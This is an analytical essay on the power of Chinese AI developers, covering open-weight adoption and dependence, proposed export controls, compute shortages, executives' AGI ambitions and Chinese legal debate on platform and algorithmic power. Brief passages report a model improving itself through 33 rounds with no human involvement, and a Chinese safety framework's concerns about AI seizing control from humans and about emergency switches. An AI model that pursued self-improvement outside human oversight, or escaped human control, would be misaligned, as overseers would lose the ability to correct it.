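Wide adoption of a model would matter little to its developer's power if releasing the weights removed the developer's influence. Chinese models are widely adopted. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. By August 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, processing 7.22 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in a week.

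These figures are a poor measure of dependence, though, because a download may sit unused and nobody can count the copies that companies run privately. Meinhardt and colleagues argue that what matters is who controls the hardware and software that turn a model into a useful service. A bank that runs Qwen on its own servers depends on Alibaba only for improvements. If it buys Qwen from Alibaba's cloud with storage and technical support, it depends on Alibaba much more. In parts of Africa, Huawei sells DeepSeek's models through its cloud, so a customer there may depend more on Huawei than on DeepSeek.

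Even customers with their own copies of a model may keep working with its developer. By March 2025, at least 72 Chinese local government agencies had built local versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems. State media said these arrangements included a feedback loop with DeepSeek's model team. The agencies could have managed without DeepSeek but found its involvement useful, and the company presumably learned what officials wanted from AI.

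American politicians have looked for the same sort of dependence in their own country. In 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees began investigating companies that use Chinese models. In their letter to Airbnb, they quoted the company's explanation that it relied on Qwen because the model was "fast and cheap", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*. They also began investigating Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor and built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi, according to a news report on Slashdot. In a third letter, the chairmen acknowledged that Chinese models can offer strong capabilities, lower costs and more customisation, according to the Select Committee's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

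The chairmen published their conclusions on November 20, 2026. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American open models instead.

If removing the models would really take years, giving a model away can create strong dependence. But the chairmen are concerned about China rather than the power of developers in general, and they had reason to stress how hard the models would be to replace. A company that has downloaded Kimi can keep using it even if Moonshot closes, and can move to Qwen or GLM when it wants something better. Its engineers may have to rewrite and retest their product, which is expensive, but Moonshot cannot prevent the switch.

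Some companies choose Chinese models to become less dependent on closed foreign providers. Cynthia Zhang, an investor at FutureX Capital, told Yicai Global that the legal AI company Harvey and the AI agent company Genspark were building their own models on Chinese ones for this reason. She added that larger companies are less willing to build on someone else's system. Open weights considerably reduce a developer's power over customers like these.

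Chinese commentators see a strategic advantage in the adoption of open models. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told Zhang Yiyi of the Global Times that closed models are products while open ones create ecosystems, and that publishing models embeds Chinese technical standards in the work of developers around the world. He meant this as praise, but a company whose standards other developers follow has influence over them, even if it never charges them.

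### Who could end the openness?

A developer can stop publishing new models. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi Jinping's July speech, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China gave two reasons Chinese companies might do so. Frontier models are becoming so expensive to train that companies will be tempted to sell exclusive access to them, and more capable models are more dangerous to release.

The party-state could decide for all Chinese developers whether they release model weights. In December 2025 Meinhardt and colleagues saw no sign of an imminent change in Chinese policy, but warned that a serious incident or national security threat could lead the government to restrict open models quickly. By July 2026 officials were discussing restrictions. Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the commerce ministry had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to consider limiting foreign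 access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Two of them said the limits might cover open models as well as closed ones. One said officials had also talked about making leaks of AI technology a national security offence.

Reuters could not learn how such limits would work, but Chinese legal experts had already proposed a system at a roundtable in May. Developers would only have to file basic open-source tools, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would stay private or inside China. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, so the proposal is worth taking seriously, but publication does not make it policy.

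The Ministry of Commerce's formal proposal in October, 商务部 (2026), was milder. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so it would not affect models that people have already downloaded. For new releases, a ministry spokesperson promised automatic licences that would let companies export almost as soon as they reported. The strictest limits would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find security flaws.

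The training data could also make a model ineligible. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that, according to the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian, the rules would ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. If officials defined those categories broadly, the rules could stop a developer from publishing an otherwise harmless model.

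Companies already have to register before they license or transfer a listed technology to foreigners. The ministry introduced this requirement on October 16, while it was still collecting comments on the longer-term rules. Six days later, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". That wording made registration sound like permission, but the ministry's announcement describes a procedure for supplying information. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' request for comment.

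Beijing has mostly allowed open releases so far. Xi publicly supported open source in July, and the October draft favours it. In DigiChina's forum, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies thought it unclear whether the discussion of limits came from worry about AI escaping human control or about foreigners acquiring Chinese know-how. The first worry would justify restricting only dangerous models, while the second could justify restricting any model that gave China an advantage.

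*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the draft controls would cover moving a restricted model to foreign servers but not using it through a Chinese company's API, website or app. If Beijing later refused to let companies publish their best weights, foreign customers could still use those models, but only through the companies' services. DeepSeek or Alibaba would then regain the power to cut off foreign customers, and the government could tell the companies when to do so.

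## Do Chinese developers expect to hold such power?

The people who run Chinese AI companies mostly describe themselves as followers, with far fewer chips than American companies and too many rivals at home. A company that expects to stay behind has little reason to picture itself ruling anyone, which probably explains part of their silence about their own power. But some of the same people expect to build AI that surpasses humans, and expect only a handful of companies to supply it.

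### Too few chips

In the leaked transcript of his May 2026 meeting with investors, Liang Wenfeng said that computing power was essentially the only gap between DeepSeek and the Americans. He thought Chinese researchers were about as talented as American ones but could run fewer experiments because they had fewer chips. Most of DeepSeek's computing power, equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, had arrived only in the previous month or two.

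Liang estimated that the largest American model used about 800 billion parameters for each piece of text it processed, while the largest Chinese models used tens of billions. Training a model as large as the American one would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, not counting any used for research. He said the whole 50 billion yuan DeepSeek was raising would not pay for it.

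Satellite images of China's data centres support his general point. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of the country's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, for the research group Epoch AI. They estimated the buildings' power capacity from their rooftop cooling equipment, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. Their central estimate of the site's computing power is equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much.

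| Computing power | Approximate H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chips, May 2026 | 20,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger site, November 2026 | 81,000 |
| Foreign capacity that Chinese companies rent, 2026 | 1,000,000 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1,100,000 |

If Liang's unit is close to an H100, all of DeepSeek's chips in May amounted to less than 2% of those in one American data centre. But Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, so counting only data centres inside China understates what they can use. The figure for rented capacity comes from the South China Morning Post, according to a summary published elsewhere.

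Chinese chips are unlikely to close the gap soon. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they doubt it can catch up by 2030.

### Too many rivals

Liang also thinks too many Chinese companies are building large models. In The Low Down's translation, he tells investors that the United States has perhaps three such companies, while China's many developers waste resources by doing the same work. He expects all but three or four to give up when they find the business is not very profitable, and he thinks it is impossible for model companies to take most of the profit from AI.

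DeepSeek's price war and MiniMax's heavy losses make the market look crowded. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, has described how models from Zhipu, Alibaba and Moonshot keep overtaking one another. Recalling Zhipu's release of GLM-4.5 in July 2025, he said, "On that particular day, we were in front" (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026).

Even the leading American companies may struggle to keep most of the profit. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reports that the success of Chinese open models has made people fear that AI models will become a commodity. If cheap models stay close enough to the best ones, the leaders will not be able to charge much more for theirs.

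A developer that trails its American rivals can still have power over its own users. People in China cannot easily switch to ChatGPT or Claude, so the answers they get from ByteDance's Doubao matter just as much even if it is three months behind the best American model. Three or four surviving developers could compete fiercely on price and still shape, within the state's limits, most of the answers that 1.4 billion people get from AI.

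### What AI leaders say to one another

Chinese AI leaders also sound like followers when they talk among themselves. On January 10, 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu held the AGI-Next summit in Beijing, with speakers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. A panel moderator asked how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and what it would take to move "from being followers today to leaders in the future".

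Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thought the probability was quite high. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, called it "a dangerous question" because his answer would dampen the mood. He put the chance at 20% and called even that very optimistic. Tang had already warned that the gap with the United States "might still be widening", since the Americans keep most of their models closed.

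Lin's estimate covers all Chinese companies together. If four of them were equally likely to take the lead, each would have a 5% chance, so an executive at any one of them could reasonably think that world leadership was somebody else's problem. (A 5% chance might still justify some preparation if the possible harm were great enough.)

Lin also explained why his company had little chance to exploit a lead that it kept private. Serving customers used up most of its computing power, while OpenAI and others put a huge share of theirs into research on the next generation of models. A developer with little computing power to spare gains less from keeping a strong model to itself.

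ChinaTalk's translation covers about half of the original transcript. In it, the speakers discuss memory, business customers and how models might learn continually, but none asks what a Chinese company should do with its power if it won.

Zhang Bo, a senior AI scientist at Tsinghua, came closest to discussing developers' own power in his closing speech. He said that the most important task was to govern people, meaning researchers and users, rather than machines. He wanted entrepreneurs to take responsibility for governance and for making sure growth benefited everyone, but he did not say who would hold them to it. Like Chen Deli of DeepSeek, he described the companies' position as a duty.

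### Alibaba's road to superintelligence

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, sounds much less like a follower. On September 24, 2025, he devoted his keynote at the company's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou to artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans and can improve itself. He treated AGI as inevitable and only a beginning. In *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, a guest column for ChinaTalk that includes the full speech, Afra considers this the first time a major Chinese technology company seriously promoted the idea.

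Wu described three stages:

- AI learns from humans by training on the knowledge they have written down.
- AI assists humans by using tools, writing software and carrying out long tasks.
- AI surpasses humans. It takes in raw data directly from the physical world, instead of relying on people's summaries, and uses the results of its own actions to retrain itself.

He wanted Alibaba to supply the infrastructure for all this, and called its cloud one of the few that could combine chips, models and global data centres. He also predicted that only five or six global cloud platforms would dominate, according to TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025).

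Sam Altman has warned against a handful of companies controlling superintelligence, and Wu described a similar outcome as a plan for growth. Wu also promised to keep Qwen open and imagined that each person might one day command the power of a hundred advanced chips, so he did not expect Alibaba to keep all the benefits. But he evidently expected Alibaba to be one of the five or six, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese executives cannot imagine holding much power.

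Wu may have been talking mainly to investors. In its introduction to Afra's column, ChinaTalk found Wu sincere but thought that Alibaba's rising share price probably explained more of the change in tone. By mid-2026, Alibaba had nevertheless invested half of the 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) it had promised for the plan, according to the *National Business Daily*. This spending shows that Alibaba expects great demand for AI, but it could expect that without believing in superintelligence.

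Wu returned to the theme at the same conference in September 2026. He estimated that machines did less than 3% as much thinking as humans but might eventually do 1,000 times as much as them. He set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, according to Alibaba's announcement, *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). That is about 70 times Cottier and Bye's estimate for the AI buildings at Horinger.

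Alibaba also reported that its Qwen3.8-Max model had spent more than a month improving itself. The model found its own weaknesses, designed experiments, produced training data and judged the results. 33 rounds of this, combined with other training techniques, raised its score on a widely used index of AI ability from 40 to 45. *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026) reported that humans took no part in the 33 rounds. Wu named this kind of self-improvement as the path to superintelligence.

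Liang would be happy for DeepSeek to be one of several trillion-scale companies. He also wants its models to help build their successors. A developer that succeeded at this could overtake its rivals while outsiders still saw it as a follower.

### Electricity or decisive power?

How much an executive worries about controlling AGI probably depends on what they think it is. If it is a decisive advantage, whoever has it first may be able to overpower everyone else, but if it is an industrial input like electricity, the important questions are how much it costs and how many factories use it.

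Nobody seems to have surveyed Chinese developers on this, so the evidence is mostly speeches and observers' impressions. It suggests that developers think of AI as something like electricity. Wu called tokens "the new electricity" in 2025. A year later he compared Alibaba's task with building power stations and grids, noting that the world now uses as much electricity in two hours as it generated in a year around 1900. Zhang Bo wanted AI to be as widely available as water or electricity.

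Officials use the same comparison. Sheng Lei, a deputy director of the State Information Centre, a government research body, told an Alibaba Cloud forum in July 2026 that kilowatt-hours are the measure to watch in industrial economies and tokens will be the one to watch in the AI economy, according to 赵, in *阿里云WAIC论坛*. The China specialist Matt Sheehan, quoted by Afra, says the government's 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy does not cite AGI as the driver of change.

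After five weeks among AI companies in Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing in 2025, Afra concluded that Chinese technologists have an AGI "faith gap", meaning that they talk about AGI constantly but do not believe in it, and judge technology by its practical uses. This is one writer's impression, and Wu and Liang are prominent exceptions. If it is right, it would help explain why engineers who talk about AGI do not ask who would control it.

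AI suppliers could do harm even if AI is like electricity. A power company can greatly influence a town because nobody there can do without it, which is one reason governments own or regulate electricity networks. If Alibaba became the main supplier of AI to Chinese industry, its customers would have at least as much reason as the town to worry about its prices, rules and ability to cut them off.

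Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, argued at the January summit that intelligence is unlike electricity because tokens from different models are not interchangeable. If he is right, a company with a better model offers something its rivals cannot, and its customers may find it hard to leave.

Liang's view is between the two. He told investors that there is no critical point on the way to AGI, so he does not expect one company to suddenly win. But he expects AI-assisted research to speed up progress, which would make even a short lead more valuable. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open models are about 4.4 months behind the best closed ones, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If progress sped up so that it doubled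 every month, for example, the same 4.4-month lead would let them handle tasks about 21 times as long.

A lead of a few months is therefore useful today but far from decisive. An executive who expects progress to continue at this pace can reasonably see AI as a competitive industry, but one who expects it to accelerate, as Liang does, has more reason to ask what the leading developer could do.

### Has the talk changed as the gap closed?

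If Chinese developers keep quiet about their own power because they are behind, they should talk about it more as they catch up. The gap has narrowed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between a publicly available closed model first reaching each major open model's score and the release of the open model's weights. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in early 2025. In 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and its Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4, was 64 days behind.

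By December 3 the gap for K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days, because no open model had improved on it. In May, Liang's estimates of China's lag had ranged from six months to two years, and he had hoped to reduce it to six months or even three. By this measure, one of his rivals was about three months behind in December. The real gap may be larger, because Raschka could compare only publicly available models, and American companies may reach the same scores earlier in private.

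Chinese developers still did not discuss their own power in the second half of 2026. When Moonshot launched K3 in July, it said nothing about what it would do if it overtook the Americans. Wu, who had once said that AGI was only the starting point, now called intelligence a commodity, a change that *Beijing Business Today* noted in its report on the conference. In September and November, DeepSeek's Liu Shengyu and Alibaba's Liu Dayiheng objected to a few companies controlling AI, but both treated openness as the remedy. The companies had become more confident, but their staff described only the dominance of others as a danger.

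This counts only moderately against the follower explanation. Six months is a short time for a company to rethink its position, and executives may judge that position by chips, where they are still far behind, rather than by test scores. The figures also describe the best Chinese model at any moment, which has come from several different companies, and none of them has led for long enough to feel secure.

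OpenAI's history is harder to reconcile with the explanation. It wrote about its possible influence over AGI in its 2018 Charter, more than four years before ChatGPT made the company famous, because it took seriously the possibility that it would build AGI. Zhipu, DeepSeek and MiniMax also aim to build AGI, so being behind should not by itself have stopped them from writing something similar.

Better evidence may come if one Chinese company pulls clearly ahead of the others or catches up with the American companies. DeepSeek may be preparing to try. It reportedly plans to install 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). If the report is accurate and these chips match the ones Liang had in mind, that is four-fifths of the number he said a model as large as the biggest American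 ones would need.

New American restrictions could delay any such test. In November 2026 Washington and American AI companies moved to stop Chinese developers from obtaining smuggled chips, renting chips abroad and training on the output of American models. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh expects this to widen the American lead to nine months, from between three and six. If he is right, Chinese executives can keep calling themselves followers for some time, regardless of what they expect to become.

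## Who in China does discuss the power of AI companies?

Chinese legal scholars openly discuss the power of technology companies, and some now include developers of large AI models. They publish in university journals, in several cases with state funding, so the subject is not taboo. Most worry about companies shutting out rivals or mistreating users. Party writers and official safety experts raise related concerns, but they usually blame the technology more than its owners.

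### Platform power and algorithmic power

Chinese scholars use the terms "platform power" (平台权力) and "algorithmic power" (算法权力) for a company's ability to steer people through software they depend on. In 2023 Chen Canqi of Xiangtan University called algorithmic power a new kind of social power, which platforms build from their technology, data and capital. Chen accused platforms of misusing data, maliciously blocking others, discriminating through algorithms and eroding the power of public authorities.

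Zhou Shangjun and Huang Dejun, of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, explained in April 2026 why this power is hard to limit. Private parties may do anything the law does not forbid, while officials need legal authorisation to act. Zhou and Huang argue that large platforms, which set rules, decide what millions of people see and score their credit, take over some functions of public bodies but, as private parties, avoid the strict rules that bind those bodies. They call this an "intermediate power", neither public nor private.

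A weakness of Zhou and Huang's theory is that it attributes much of this power to the technology itself. In one of their examples, a housing compound's face-recognition system automatically restricts entry for residents who owe management fees. Somebody decided that the system should check for debts, but Zhou and Huang say that only the system is exercising power here, not the government or the management company. If nobody is responsible for an algorithm's decisions, its owner does not have to acknowledge any power over them.

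Scholars also apply these ideas to the state. Sun Xiaoxia argued in 2024 that "digital private power" and "digital public power" had both formed and both threatened human rights. In 2025 Yu Shengqi wrote in the journal of the National Prosecutors College that large models used in government decisions are a new digital public power. Yu wants clear limits on when officials may rely on the models, and due process when they do.

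Yu writes about how officials make decisions, not who governs China. Even so, such articles weaken one explanation for the founders' silence, which is that any discussion of a company's power over AI leads too quickly to the government's power. Law professors have discussed both, though a founder may feel less free to do so because he could lose his company.

An even more direct criticism appeared in May 2026, when Jishou University's social science journal printed a translation of an article by Federico Cugurullo, a geographer at Trinity College Dublin. He argues that humans still control AI, but that this control belongs to a few powerful interests and is exercised through undemocratic decisions. He wants citizens to be able to guide AI's development or prevent it altogether. Chinese editors were therefore willing to print the general argument, although a foreign author's criticism of unnamed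 interests is safer to publish than a Chinese author's criticism of Alibaba.

### From platforms to large models

Chen Bing and Dong Siyan of Nankai University extended the argument to general-purpose AI models in June 2025. They describe a market that has too many similar products but is also at risk of monopoly, because a few companies hold most of the data, computing power and skilled staff. A dominant developer could overcharge the businesses that build on its model, impose unfair terms or tie its AI to its other products.

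Chen and Dong do not regard open source as a reliable safeguard against monopoly, although staff at DeepSeek and Alibaba present it as the remedy. They think a developer could use open models to attract other programmers, collect data and users, and then close its interfaces once it dominates the market. They do not accuse any Chinese company of planning this.

In a 2026 article, Wang Lei, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, calls large technology companies the only source of monopoly risk in generative AI. Wang describes a loop in which a model with more users collects more feedback, improves faster and so attracts still more users. This makes it hard for a newcomer with few users to compete. Many smaller developers must also rent computing power from large companies that sell competing models, which adds to the problem.

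Wang lists ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama as models whose makers could extend their power over the businesses that depend on these models. Chinese developers have not made such statements about themselves. The Ministry of Justice funded the research, so at least one part of the government considers the subject worth studying.

Nearly all of Wang's examples of questionable conduct involve American companies. Google paid Reddit $60 million a year for its users' new posts, and Reddit then blocked other companies' search crawlers. Meta required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission before using Llama 3.1. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI and pressed its board to bring back Sam Altman after the board fired him. Wang includes Chinese companies in the general argument but does not accuse them of misconduct,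 perhaps because there were more foreign investigations to draw on.

Both articles contain little about a developer's power to use the best models before anyone else, because they examine how a company treats its rivals and customers, and a model that a developer keeps to itself has no customers. They also contain little about what a developer trains its model to say, which Zhou and Huang's broader theory covers better.

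### What the law forbids

Chinese law recognises that an AI company could abuse its position. Article 4 of the 2023 Interim Measures, the rules behind model filing, forbids using advantages in algorithms, data or platforms for monopoly or unfair competition. The general Anti-Monopoly Law also applies, and regulators used it to fine Alibaba in 2021 for abusing its market dominance. In 2026 China added guidelines to help internet platforms comply with antitrust law.

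Chen and Dong find these rules too vague for AI. They point out that Chinese law bans abuses of algorithms and data only in principle, whereas the European Union lists specific duties for its largest platforms. Chinese regulators also normally have to define a market and show that a company dominates it, which is difficult when one model is used in medicine, banking and education. Companies must report a merger only if their turnover is large enough, so a developer that gives its models away could avoid review even if it has great influence.

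Chinese regulators have taken some enforcement action in related markets. Shanghai's market regulator penalised Ningbo Sumscope in what Chen and Dong call China's first antitrust case over financial data. The company had gained exclusive rights to sell a broker's live bond-trading data and refused to sell less than 700,000 yuan's worth. Wang's example from China is the investigation of Nvidia, an American company. It is unclear whether regulators have punished any Chinese developer under Article 4.

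A comprehensive AI law could be more specific. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China delayed its plans for one while it was trying to catch up after the release of ChatGPT. Scholars have written complete drafts of their own, which could include duties that would limit a developer's power. But a new law may well focus on other dangers. A June 2026 article in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* opens with the public's fears about AI, which include discrimination, loss of privacy, unemployment and domination by machines, but not domination by the companies that own them.

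### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The government's most detailed list of AI dangers largely leaves out corporate power. The list is in a framework by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC. The framework is not binding, but it guides the standards that Chinese developers later have to meet.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists 26 risks, none of which is market concentration or a company's control over AI. Several concern power held by something other than AI companies. Foreign countries might cut off chips and software, social media bots might determine what the public talks about, and AI itself might attempt "to seize control from humans". TC260 comes closer to discussing corporate power when it calls for strict measures against AI systems that build profiles of users' identities, preferences and ways of thinking.

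A TC260 proposal could nevertheless restrain developers. It would register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" pass a threshold and require safeguards from the design and research stage onwards. If regulators applied these requirements to models that a company uses only internally, they would close the largest gap in the filing rules.

Version 2.0 followed in September 2025, with Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that this version is the first to warn about open models. If thousands of businesses build on one model, a flaw in it can spread to all of their products. TC260 is worried about defects, but dependence on a few models could also let a developer affect these businesses deliberately, by changing its terms or its model's opinions.

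The new version also sorts risks into five grades. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the grades depend on where people use an AI system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. A chatbot with 200 million users could therefore count as riskier than the same chatbot with 2,000. A regulator could use the grades to demand more of the largest developers, although they measure a system's risk rather than its owner's influence.

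TC260 now also discusses AI's effects on society, including lost jobs and emotional dependence on chatbots. It expects capital, technology and data to become more important as labour loses value, according to Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. This seems to be the closest the framework comes to a claim that AI's owners will gain power over everyone else. But the passage is about employment. Neither Sheehan and Singer nor SESEC mentions a warning about monopoly or corporate control, so if the framework contains one, it is not prominent.

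Version 2.0 also says humans must keep "the final decision-making authority" over AI, with emergency switches for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer interpret the fear that AI will escape human control as also a fear that it will escape the party's control. But the principle only requires that a human decide, so it would allow a developer's chief executive to make the final decision alone.

### Whose power does the party's journal defend?

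In July 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai, the party's theoretical journal Qiushi published an essay under the pen name Wen Ping. The China specialist Rebecca Arcesati probably had this essay in mind when she wrote in DigiChina's forum. She thought the essay she discussed suggested the party was moving towards a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgment and power as well as preventing AI from becoming uncontrollable.

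Wen defends the power of human beings in general and sees technology as the threat to it. Wen fears that people will stop thinking for themselves and obey algorithms, and that workers will become appendages of the machines they help to train. The greater danger, in Wen's view, is that society will become a giant testing ground for algorithms, in which AI decides who gets information, resources and opportunities while ordinary people "can neither understand nor question its operating logic".

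This describes well what a powerful developer could do to the public, except that Wen puts AI in charge. Somebody has to train the model, choose its goals and connect it to decisions about jobs or loans. Wen does not ask whether a company or a government department would do this, although people would be unable to question either.

Wen does address companies when proposing solutions, calling for clear legal limits on platforms and developers and for ways to hold them accountable when they abuse technology. Wen also wants ethics reviews from research to use, and better public education about AI. Wen therefore accepts that developers can do harm, but treats this as misconduct and does not ask whether a law-abiding company could have too much power.

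Wen cites Marx for the idea that machines are tools and should not dominate people, but Marx was at least as interested in who owned the machines. A 2025 article in a Beijing Institute of Technology journal applies that concern to algorithms, arguing that they serve capital and that society should limit capital's control over them. Qiushi could have made the same argument in orthodox Marxist terms, so its vagueness about owners was probably a choice, though the essay gives no reason for it.

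### Who should restrain the companies?

These writers mostly combine several remedies, but they differ in how far they trust regulators, users and the companies themselves.

| Writer | Power that causes concern | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Canqi, 2023 | Platforms' control of people through algorithms | New individual rights, special duties for the largest platforms, antitrust enforcement |
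| Huang Shaokun, 2025 | Platforms' ability to favour their own products | Fair procedures, rights for merchants, more democratic decisions inside platforms |
| Chen and Dong, 2025 | Dominant developers' control of data, computing power and models | Market studies, earlier antitrust action, some duties to share |
| Wang, 2026 | Large technology companies' control of what AI developers need | Self-regulation backed by antitrust enforcement |
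| Zhou and Huang, 2026 | Domination through data and algorithms | Digital rights and legal limits |
| Wen, 2026 | AI's power over people | Laws, ethics reviews, accountability for companies, public education |

Huang Shaokun of Wuhan University wants regulators to use antitrust law less against platforms that favour their own products, partly to help Chinese platforms compete internationally. Huang would instead give merchants rights and have platforms make their internal decisions more democratically. If an AI developer did the same, its customers might gain a say in how its models behave, whereas Liang Wenfeng's consensus includes only his own staff.

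Wang trusts companies more than the others do, and proposes that each large company set up an antitrust committee to check products before release, audit algorithms, and hear complaints from businesses that use its models. Regulators could first send a warning letter or summon the company's legal representative. They could open a formal investigation if the company still did not improve, or as soon as they had preliminary evidence that it was monopolising data or computing power, and would punish it if they found that it had broken the law. Although companies know their own technology best, Wang also identifies them as the only source of the danger, and does not explain why a committee that answers to a company's managers would stop them from doing something profitable.

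Even the critics are wary of restraining companies too much. Wang wants "appropriate prevention" of monopoly, not its complete elimination. Chen and Dong think a dominant developer should share some data or models, within limits, because companies invest in AI for profit. They note that when the United States broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1984, the research budget of its Bell Labs shrank sharply.

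Nearly all these remedies depend on the state. Regulators would enforce antitrust law, and lawmakers would have to create the new rights before users could rely on them. The scholars also have limited influence. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that academics still debate AI governance intensely, but that much of this debate seems to have little effect on policy.

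The proposals suggest a division of labour in which scholars identify excessive power, officials decide what to do about it, and companies comply. The remedies don't require companies to discuss their own power, though none of the writers tells them not to. A developer could do everything Wang asks, for example, without telling its users that it might become too powerful. Wang would have companies explain the basic rules of their algorithms to the public, but those testing a new product under the regulator's supervision would report any problems to the regulator.
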